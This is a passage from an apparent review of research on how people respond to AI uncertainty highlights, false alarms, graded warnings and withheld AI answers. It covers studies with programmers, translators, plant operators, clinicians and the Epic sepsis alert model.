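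Even good highlights may lead people to stop looking too early. In one task, the likely-edit highlight marked a single stray "0". Deleting it made the program pass all the tests the programmers could see, but the program would still fail in one special case. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the faulty program, about the same share as in the other two groups. They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for those who made the same mistake without highlights. With so few people, this is only a hint, but it is consistent with users treating code without highlights as correct.

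#### A similar test with translators

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task. The translators corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social-media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights. A second saw highlights where the translation model's uncertainty was high, measured by how much its word probabilities varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. A third saw highlights on errors predicted by XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked. The fourth saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed, which is close to the method that had helped the programmers.

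None of the highlights made translators consistently faster, not even those based on other translators' corrections. A translator's usual pace predicted their speed better than the kind of highlight did. The text also mattered. Compared with their own speed on a later task without highlights, two thirds of the translators who had highlights were slower on the medical abstracts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds were faster on the social-media posts, by up to a factor of three.

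The experiment had only three translators for each kind of highlight in each language, so it could have missed a moderate gain in speed. Highlights may also help less in translation than in programming, because a professional who has to deliver a correct text reads every sentence against the original anyway and will notice many of the errors without help. Highlights save this person little searching, and each one takes time to consider. Sarti and colleagues found that editing took longer when more of the text was highlighted. The programmers often knew from a failed test that something was wrong and had to find out where, which an accurate highlight could show them.

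## Experiments with alarms: false alarms, misses and graded warnings

One of the programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment ignored the highlights on improbable tokens because there were so many of them. Researchers have studied this reaction to alarms in cockpits and control rooms for decades. They call it the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond slowly or stop responding after many false alarms. Warnings on AI output work much like these alarms, because both appear when a signal crosses a threshold.

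### How a better AI can make warnings worse

As with the rain forecasts in the introduction, an unchanged detector based on the invented signal B gives mostly false alarms once the AI is rarely wrong. If the software flags the 300 answers with B's lower score, it flags 82.5% of the errors and 16.9% of the right answers. When 20% of answers are wrong, 55% of the warnings mark real errors. If the AI improves until only 2% are wrong and those two percentages stay the same, only about 9% of the warnings do, although the AUROC is still 0.83.

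The calculation is simpler in odds. If $b$ is the base rate, $H$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{H}{F}$$

Here $H/F$ is 4.9, so a warning multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 4.9. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.2 to 1 with the weaker AI, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 10 with the better one. For 55% of warnings to be correct again without missing more errors, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 1.4%.

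Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that a danger detector's warnings may be mostly false even if it is very sensitive and has a very strict threshold. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of a baggage scanner that correctly classifies 95% of dangerous bags and 95% of harmless ones. If 1% of bags are dangerous, only 16% of its alarms are true.

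A warning that is right 9% of the time can still be useful. Someone for whom an error is 20 times as bad as a check should check any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong, so they should check the answers with a warning and skip the others, of which only 0.4% are wrong. But our earlier reader, who loses 4 from an error and 1 from a check, should now ignore every warning. The weaker AI's warnings helped anyone for whom an error was between 1.8 and 20 times as bad as a check, while the better AI's warnings help only people for whom it is between about 11 and 230 times as bad.

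### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A warning system influences two decisions. *Compliance* is acting when a warning appears, and *reliance on silence* is accepting an output unchecked because no warning appeared. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer suggested that these might be two separate dimensions of trust. An ideal user's compliance depends on the system's positive predictive value, and their reliance on silence depends on its negative predictive value. Meyer's participants adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and they kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the other information participants were using. Highlights inside a text may be similarly hard to ignore, since a reader can't read the words without seeing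 the highlights.

Getty and colleagues measured how fast people respond to warnings. People mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were, according to the summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014).

Manzey and colleagues then tested a wider range in four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red or green light showed whether an automatic system judged the product faulty. Participants couldn't inspect the container themselves, but could have it reworked or let it pass. Meanwhile, they did sums to order chemicals. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether they had reworked a good container or passed a faulty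 one.

The light turned red for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 by the bell-curve formula in the previous section, which is within the range reported for language models on factual questions. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty. Because the penalties were equal, it was best to rework a container if it was more likely to be faulty than good, and the last column of the table follows from this rule.

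| Faulty containers | Red lights that were true | Green lights that were right | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | Let everything pass |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | Let everything pass |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | Pass on green; on red it makes no difference |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | Follow the lights |
| 81% | 90% | 41% | Rework everything |

The lights would therefore have helped an ideal user in only one of the five groups. Participants had enough information to work this out, because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen the system's exact record.

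By the second half of the experiment, participants responded to about 16% of red lights when 10% were true alarms, and to nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were. Of the 35 participants whose red lights were true alarms at most half of the time, 16 ignored at least 90% of the lights, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all.

Participants could not tell true red lights from false ones, so responding to only some of them was a poor policy. In the group where 30% of the red lights were true, the people who did this responded to 47% of them on average. At that rate, about 51% of their decisions would be right, compared with 70% if they had ignored every red light. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these people compromised because they were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm appeared. In an earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded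 to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called *probability matching*.

So ignoring alarms when many were false was often the right choice in this game, but it would be the wrong choice in a plant where a missed fault does far more damage than an unnecessary repair.

### When people can check the alarm

Someone who sees a warning on an AI's answer can often investigate before deciding. In the second experiment, 80 new participants could also investigate, by opening an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. This took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals.

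The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the red lights were false, people checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more. As a result, people with the least accurate alarms made the best decisions after a red light. They were right 98% of the time when 10% of red lights were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true, because people with better alarms more often acted without checking. People were willing to take a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes carried the same penalty.

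Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but it may have lost participants few points. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, people placed about 14 fewer orders per block of 100 containers than participants in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. When 10% of alarms were true, checking every red light would catch about four faulty containers per block, worth 16 points. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments and the 14 orders are an average over three groups.

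Making checks slower had little effect. In the third experiment, with 60 people, a check took about 14 seconds instead of 8. Participants checked slightly less often, but the pattern was the same, and only three people ignored more than 80% of the red lights.

Giving people more to do had a larger effect. The fourth experiment added a third task, in which 60 new participants opened and closed valves in a fixed order. When 10% of red lights were true, people now ignored most of the red lights, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, people still checked most of the red lights.

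The extra work also made people rely more on the absence of an alarm. In the second experiment, participants checked almost none of the green lights when 98% of them were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. With the third task, they checked only about 9% when 93% were right. An option to check is therefore a much better safeguard for people who have time to use it.

### Do false alarms also damage reliance on silence?

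If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should make people distrust alarms without affecting how they respond to silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They had to report when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

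One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The first caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were correct and no failure occurred while it was silent. The second gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. Participants knew which kind of mistake to expect.

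People with the false-alarm-prone system were worse at telling failures from normal readings than people with the miss-prone system or no alarm. Their sensitivity $d'$, which measures this ability, was 2.04, compared with 2.61 for people with the miss-prone system and 3.03 for those with no alarm. People with the miss-prone system noticed 95% of the failures it missed, presumably because they knew they had to watch the gauge.

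The false-alarm-prone system also disrupted the joystick task before any alarm had sounded, with clearly higher tracking error than with a perfect alarm. The error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone system and 182 with the miss-prone one, but that difference could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, because people kept checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though the false-alarm-prone system never missed a failure.

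Another possible explanation is that participants looked at the gauge during silence to prepare for the next alarm, not because they distrusted the silence. The false-alarm-prone system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so participants could expect an alarm within seconds. Because the safe range changed with every trial, they may have been reading it in advance so that they could check the alarm quickly.

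Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. In their first experiment, everyone in the three groups with the fewest faulty containers passed nearly every container that got a green light, although between 50% and 90% of the red lights were false alarms. Participants who distrusted a green light could only rework the container, whereas Dixon's participants could glance at the gauge. But in the second experiment, where participants could check, the group with the most false alarms relied on green lights the most. That group's green lights were also the most trustworthy, which could have hidden a smaller effect of false alarms.

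Some false alarms can be worth having. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They consider miss-prone systems harmful to performance. But the ratio of false alarms to misses is a poor guide to how many alarms are true, so this result doesn't mean that people tolerate mostly false alarms. Signal B has almost the same ratio, with 135 false alarms and 35 misses, when 55% of its warnings are true. When the AI's error rate falls to 2%, Signal B gives about 47 false alarms for every miss.

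### What people know about the detector

Users respond better to a detector if they know its predictive values. Du and colleagues had 60 participants steer simulated drones while an imperfect detector searched the drones' photographs for threats, which appeared in 30% of trials. Participants had to leave the steering display to look at the photographs. The researchers gave each group of participants a different description of the same detector.

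One group learned that 54% of the alarms and 92% of the silences from the weaker of two detectors were right. A second group learned that this detector was right 74% of the time overall. The third learned that it caught 87% of threats and stayed silent in 69% of safe cases. When the detector was silent, the three groups accepted this without looking 84%, 47% and 38% of the time, respectively. The third group had the lowest total score with both detectors, although all groups found the threats about equally well. It lost points on the steering task, which it interrupted too often.

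The third group's figures are the kind developers use to evaluate detectors, so giving them to users may not help. Du and colleagues go too far, however, in treating a reliance rate close to the negative predictive value as ideal. If there is no error in 92% of the cases where the alarm stays silent, checking a random 8% of those cases, which is probability matching again, finds few of the errors. An ideal user would check all of the silent cases or none, depending on how the effort of checking compares with the harm from missed errors.

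### Two, three or four stages

A system can have several kinds of alarm that differ in how likely they are to be true. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared systems with two, three and four stages in the chemical-plant game. The 44 students who took part could not check the containers, 30% of which were faulty. All three systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers and a green light for the rest.

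| System | Alert | Share true | Number of alerts | Alerts people responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three stages | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| Four stages | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer again with four. This was mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they passed did not change significantly.

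The response counts suggest why. Participants couldn't tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so their responses imply about 35 wrong decisions after alerts with the two-stage system, 22 with three stages and 18 with four. A user who made as few mistakes as possible would make about 29, 17 and 17. The fourth stage doesn't help that user because amber alerts are true exactly half of the time, so responding to them all leads to as many mistakes as ignoring them all. Participants still benefited from the fourth stage because it led them to ignore almost all yellow alerts. With three stages, they had responded to nearly a quarter of them.

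A stricter binary alarm might have worked just as well. If the light turned red only for containers that the four-stage system marked amber or red, it would give 34 alarms, 68% of them true. Someone who followed all of them would also make about 17 mistakes. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that their participants used the four-stage system in this way, treating yellow as green.

The user's threshold for acting determines which stages are useful. Someone who should act whenever the chance of a fault is above 25% gains nothing from the three-stage system, because the chance is higher than that for both of its alerts. The four-stage system lets that person skip the yellow alerts, which are true only 18% of the time. More stages can therefore help people with different stakes, much as a calibrated number does.

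#### Graded messages on baggage scans

Extra warning stages appeared to do harm in an experiment by Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*. Participants searched X-ray images of bags for forbidden items, which were present in 30% of the images. A simulated AI advised either "Danger" or "Safe", or used a four-stage scale that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Every participant used both formats, and the advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

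At 70% or 80% reliability, people's performance did not differ significantly between binary and graded messages. At 90% reliability, people did significantly better with binary messages. Their average $d'$ with graded messages was 1.87, well below the 2.56 they could have reached by following the AI every time.

The less certain messages can't fully explain this result. At 90% reliability, they appeared on only 16 of every 100 images. Someone who guessed at random on all 16 and followed the AI on the others would have a $d'$ of about 2.3. So people must also have overruled some of the confident messages or failed to take them in. With only six participants in each group, one or two people could have produced much of the effect. Of the 21 recruits, 18 had usable datasets, but the article explains only one exclusion.

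Together, the two experiments suggest that extra stages are most useful when people can't judge the case themselves and many binary alarms are false. Participants in the baggage study could see every image, and at 90% reliability about four in five binary "Danger" messages were true. The extra stages therefore had less to improve, but this doesn't explain why they would make things worse.

### From alarms to AI output

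The base-rate calculation applies to any signal triggered at a threshold, so a developer who releases a more accurate model should recalculate how many warnings are true and may need a stricter threshold. The findings on how people respond are harder to apply to AI. The alarms in these experiments reported faulty products, failing gauges or hidden threats, whereas someone reading an AI's answer may be able to judge it without help, so a warning can repeat doubts they already have.

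Checking may also be less rewarding. In the chemical-plant game, a check settled the question within seconds. Verifying a diagnosis or a legal argument can take much longer and still leave the reader unsure. Manzey and colleagues say they don't know how much certainty a check must provide to prevent the cry-wolf effect.

Workload differs too. The trained operators who use real alarms are often busy with something else. Most of the experiments reproduced this workload by adding a second task, though the participants were students. An editor whose only job is reviewing AI translations may have time to check doubtful warnings. Someone who consults a chatbot in the middle of other work is more like the participants with three tasks, who ignored most alarms when only 10% were true.

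The largest difference may be in what people learn about the system. The plant operators practised with feedback and saw the exact record of false alarms and misses. Most people who use AI have neither. They discover a false alarm when they check a flagged answer and find nothing wrong, but they may never notice an error that came without a warning. They might lose trust in the warnings while still trusting answers that have none, even if the detector misses many errors. None of these experiments tested this, because participants learned about both kinds of mistake.

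## Experiments in which the AI withholds its answer

Software can also use the threshold to hide the AI's answer, rather than show it with a warning, and leave the decision to the person. This might prevent overreliance better, because people can ignore a warning but can't follow a wrong answer they haven't seen. But it also removes any help the answer would have given.

### What a simulated team assumes

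Risk–coverage curves describe only the cases the AI answers. To estimate how well the AI and a person do together, researchers have to add the person's results on the other cases. If $\kappa$ is the coverage, $r$ the selective risk and $h$ the person's accuracy on the withheld cases, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = \kappa(1-r) + (1-\kappa)h$$

For example, signal B gives 70% coverage at 5% risk, meaning the AI answers 70% of the questions and gets 5% of those wrong. If a reader working alone gets 60% of the 300 doubtful questions right, the team's accuracy is 66.5% + 18%, or 84.5%.

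Researchers usually take the value of $h$ from old records. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers collect decisions from people and from the AI separately, on the same cases, and then combine them in a simulation. This relies on an *independence assumption*, that someone who learns that the AI has withheld its answer will decide exactly as they would have without the AI.

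The records must also cover the cases where the AI would withhold its answer, because people tend to struggle with the cases that are hard for the AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 76% of the time in cases where the AI's predictions were mostly right, but only 62% of the time where they were mostly wrong. A simulation that used the clinicians' average accuracy for the withheld cases would be too optimistic. Using their accuracy on the withheld cases avoids this, but it doesn't show how telling them that the AI has withheld its answer would affect their decisions.

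### Wildlife photographs

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested the independence assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Many of these photographs show no animal because heat or wind triggered the camera, and animals in the others can be far away or partly hidden. The researchers built a system that labels each photograph "animal" or "no animal" but defers to a person when its score falls in an uncertain range.

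Bondi and colleagues showed 198 online participants 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, chosen so that its hidden prediction was right for half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a notice that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures in the bottom row are derived from averages they report.

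| | No notice of deferral | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction hidden** | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| **Prediction shown** | about 56% | about 59% |

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice to mean that the photograph was difficult, and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people spent on each photograph, which could have helped test this.

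Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy, although the prediction was right as often as it was wrong. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy rose by about 5 points on the photographs the AI had classified correctly and fell by about 9 on those it had classified wrongly. Without any message, people's answers already matched the AI's on 70% of the photographs it had classified correctly, so a correct prediction could improve few answers. Their answers matched on only 45% of the photographs it had classified wrongly, so a wrong prediction could mislead people on more of them.

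The experiment doesn't quite compare deferral with working alone, because every participant had practised with the AI and saw all four kinds of message in the same session. They didn't know that the AI had deferred on every photograph, so when they saw no notice, they may have assumed the photograph was easy and looked at it less carefully. Part of the 3.5-point gain would then come from worse performance without the notice, and the gain over people who had never heard of the AI would be smaller.

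According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving people suitable cases. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

### Breathless patients

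Jabbour and colleagues included a baseline without AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, almost all of whom practised hospital medicine, and gave them descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have several of these or none. For each patient, the clinician rated how likely each cause was and chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

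The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that the cause was likely. This gave 135 predictions for 45 patients. The researchers marked 28 of these predictions as potentially harmful, but about 11% of those 28 were correct.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it, three of whom had at least one potentially harmful prediction. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, the software replaced the potentially harmful predictions with the notice "the model defers to you". Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral could appear whether or not the tool predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

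The table covers only the 28 potentially harmful predictions. A missed treatment is a false negative, counted as a share of the conditions patients had. An unneeded treatment is a false positive, counted as a share of the conditions they didn't have.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
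| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Right diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

(The researchers estimated each row with a separate statistical model, so the rates don't add up exactly.)

Wrong advice made treatment decisions clearly worse. Withholding it brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed a statistically significant 11 points above that level. With the advice withheld, overall treatment accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

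The evidence against the independence assumption is weaker for diagnoses, the study's preregistered main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was almost the same with withheld predictions as without AI, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. However, accuracy counts both false and missed diagnoses, and clinicians made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real ones. A simulation that tracked only accuracy would therefore have looked right while getting both error rates wrong.

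Withholding an answer still seems better than showing wrong advice. *Know What Not To Know* (2023) found the same in a simpler task, in which 108 participants labelled sentences with the help of suggestions. They chose significantly worse labels when the suggestions were wrong than when the system abstained.

### Why clinicians missed more treatments

Nearly all the withheld predictions were wrong, so when a patient had one of these conditions, the AI had usually rated it unlikely. Clinicians left 41% of these conditions untreated when they saw that rating, and 42% when they saw a notice that the AI had deferred.

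Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, despite the instructions. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions that still had a score. If the screen shows that pneumonia is likely and gives no score for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind first, and it explains why the patient is short of breath.

The second explanation could account for the difference from the wildlife study. Someone looking at a single photograph has to answer the one question the AI didn't, and the notice directs attention to it. A clinician considering three possible causes can settle on those the AI did score. But the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and baselines, so the number of questions may not be the reason.

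The order of the cases could also have contributed. All the clinicians handled their first three cases without AI, and nobody worked without it throughout. If clinicians become less inclined to treat as they work through cases, missed treatments would rise in both groups, as they did. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two randomised groups, in which withholding reduced unneeded treatments by 14 points compared with wrong advice and left missed treatments about the same.

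Experience may help people interpret the notice. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments were 13 points higher when the AI withheld its prediction than when there was no AI. Among the 78 who had used one, the increase was 2 points. The researchers didn't test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The researchers suggest that formal training could teach clinicians to keep considering a condition after the AI withholds a prediction about it.

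### A nearly perfect signal

The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that any harm would come from people's reactions and not from a poor signal. No real system could do this. Of the 28 withheld predictions, about 25 were wrong and 3 were right. The AI was right on 91% of the other 107, so about 10 wrong predictions remained visible. The experiment therefore withheld about 71% of the wrong predictions and only 3% of the right ones.

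The bell-curve formula used earlier gives an AUROC of about 0.96 for this signal. An AI using a signal with an AUROC of 0.80, which is typical of language models on factual questions, would have to withhold about 27 right predictions to catch the same 25 wrong ones, and clinicians would lose the help of those right predictions. The experiment therefore tested withholding under unusually favourable conditions, but missed treatments still rose.

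### How much the simulated score changes

When people's accuracy on withheld cases changes, the team's accuracy changes by that amount times the share of cases withheld. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, this share was 28 of 135 predictions, or 21%. The table combines their treatment results for the 107 predictions that everyone saw and the 28 potentially harmful ones. In the two simulated rows, the AI decides alone wherever it gives a prediction.

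| | 107 other predictions | 28 potentially harmful predictions | All 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 76% | 62% | 73.1% |
| Clinicians who see every prediction | 81% | 50% | 74.6% |
| Simulated team, with independence | 91% | 62% | 85.0% |
| Simulated team, with the observed shift | 91% | 55% | 83.5% |
| Clinicians with withheld predictions | 83% | 55% | 77.2% |

The shift from 62% to 55% lowers the simulated score by about 1.5 points, but the real clinicians scored 7.8 points below the simulation. Most of that gap arises because the simulation lets the AI decide the other 107 cases, whereas the clinicians decided those cases themselves and were right less often than the AI. This kind of simulation suits software that acts on its own when confident, but it overstates the result when a person can overrule every prediction.

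The independence assumption matters more when the AI withholds more of its predictions. If it withheld half of them, the same 7-point shift would lower the team's accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues had their system defer on only about 1% of photographs, so their 3.5-point gain would raise the team's overall accuracy by less than 0.04 points.

A wrong value of $h$ can also put the threshold in the wrong place. To maximise accuracy, a developer should withhold a prediction if the person is more likely to be right than the AI. Suppose people got 62% of borderline cases right in past records, but get only 55% right once they see the notice. Withholding a prediction with a 58% chance of being right then appears to raise expected accuracy on that case by 4 percentage points, but actually lowers it by 3.

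None of these scores distinguishes a missed treatment from an unneeded one. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure. If so, the 1.5-point drop in accuracy understates the harm, because missed treatments increased while unneeded ones hardly changed.

### When language models decline to answer

Two experiments from 2026 show how people interpret a missing answer from a language model and how it affects their response to the model's other answers. Neither measured how well people decided on the questions the model left unanswered, so they can't confirm or refute the rise in missed treatments.

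In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a model's responses to 18 general questions. The model refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. In every group, half of the answers it gave were right.

People rated the model as less confident when it refused than when it answered, so they read a refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that question. But compared with people whose model never refused, they didn't rate the other answers as more accurate or more confident. Their ratings were right in this case, because the researchers had rotated the refusals across questions, so the remaining answers were no better.

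Real selective prediction should make the remaining answers more reliable. If an AI withheld the 300 answers with signal B's lower score, the other 700 would be 95% accurate instead of 80%. A reader who loses 8 from an error and 1 from a check should then accept all 700, at an expected loss of 280. If the reader still assumed 80% accuracy, they would check every answer and lose 700. Developers may therefore have to tell people how accurate the remaining answers are.

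People were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a short reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. A developer who used satisfaction to set the threshold for withholding answers would therefore tend to withhold too few. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study showed a similar bias when they rated confident advice as more useful.

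#### Silence and later advice

Withholding one answer can also change how people treat the next. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Participants answered, saw advice written by a language model and could then change their answer. One group saw the message "No advice available" instead of advice on two randomly chosen decisions, and knew that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial. The other group always got advice. Both groups got sound advice on the last two decisions.

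The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted this later advice 53% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld advice from them, compared with 38% if they had always received advice. The other participants accepted it 68% of the time with earlier withholding and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of withholding differed significantly between the two self-rated skill groups (p = 0.016).

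Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes withheld its answer, while other participants reported no difference. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points, and participants reported their effort after making all the decisions.

The comparison group may explain some of the rest. In the two situations where the AI otherwise stayed silent, it recommended one good option to this group, even if they had already chosen another that was equally good. Such advice could put off people who trust their own judgment, so the experiment may partly show the effect of avoiding pointless advice. However, the researchers found no link between how often the AI had disagreed with these experts and how often they later accepted its advice, though the group was small.

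The clinicians showed little sign of a similar effect. On the predictions that everyone saw, they made the right treatment decision 83% of the time when the AI withheld others and 81% when it showed them all. But they had only six patients with AI support, and the researchers didn't test whether clinicians who were sure of their own skills reacted differently.

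## Warnings in daily use: evidence from hospitals and other workplaces

Hospital software has interrupted doctors and nurses with warnings for years, and researchers have counted how often staff act on them. These warnings are about a patient, a scan or a prescription, not an error in an AI's output. A doctor who ignores a sepsis alert keeps using their own judgment, while a reader who ignores a warning about an AI's answer accepts that answer. In both cases, though, the problem being warned about is usually rare, and the person has other work to do and may already know about it.

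### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection. It damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals use it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUROC of 0.63.

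Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, or 7%. At the hospital's threshold, the software flagged 6,971, or 18%, including 843 with sepsis. It therefore detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, compared with 15 patients picked at random.

Even this overstates what the alerts added. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If the others would have been treated promptly without an alert, about one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment was late.

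Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

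Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They calculated the model's performance on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Cases detected | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
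| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before that and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Before any of these orders, the model did no better than chance, and the share of alerts that were correct was about the same as the share of hospitalizations with sepsis (4.9%). Part of the drop may come from the model having less data that early. But a clinician who has just ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis gains little from an alert about it, so the AUROC of 0.87 barely reflects the alert's value to that clinician.

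In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responds to the 2021 study by saying that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would also miss more sepsis cases, and the model was already missing two thirds of them.

#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in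 each one so that the alerts detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere. At the same detection rate, only 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were true. The new version also kept most of its discrimination, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

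MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four systems, but a smaller share of its alerts was true than in Oregon or at Emory, because sepsis was so rare among its patients. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own detection and false-alarm rates, about half of its alerts would have been true. The alarm experiments showed the same base-rate effect. The systems also used different thresholds. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert only in Michigan, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold.

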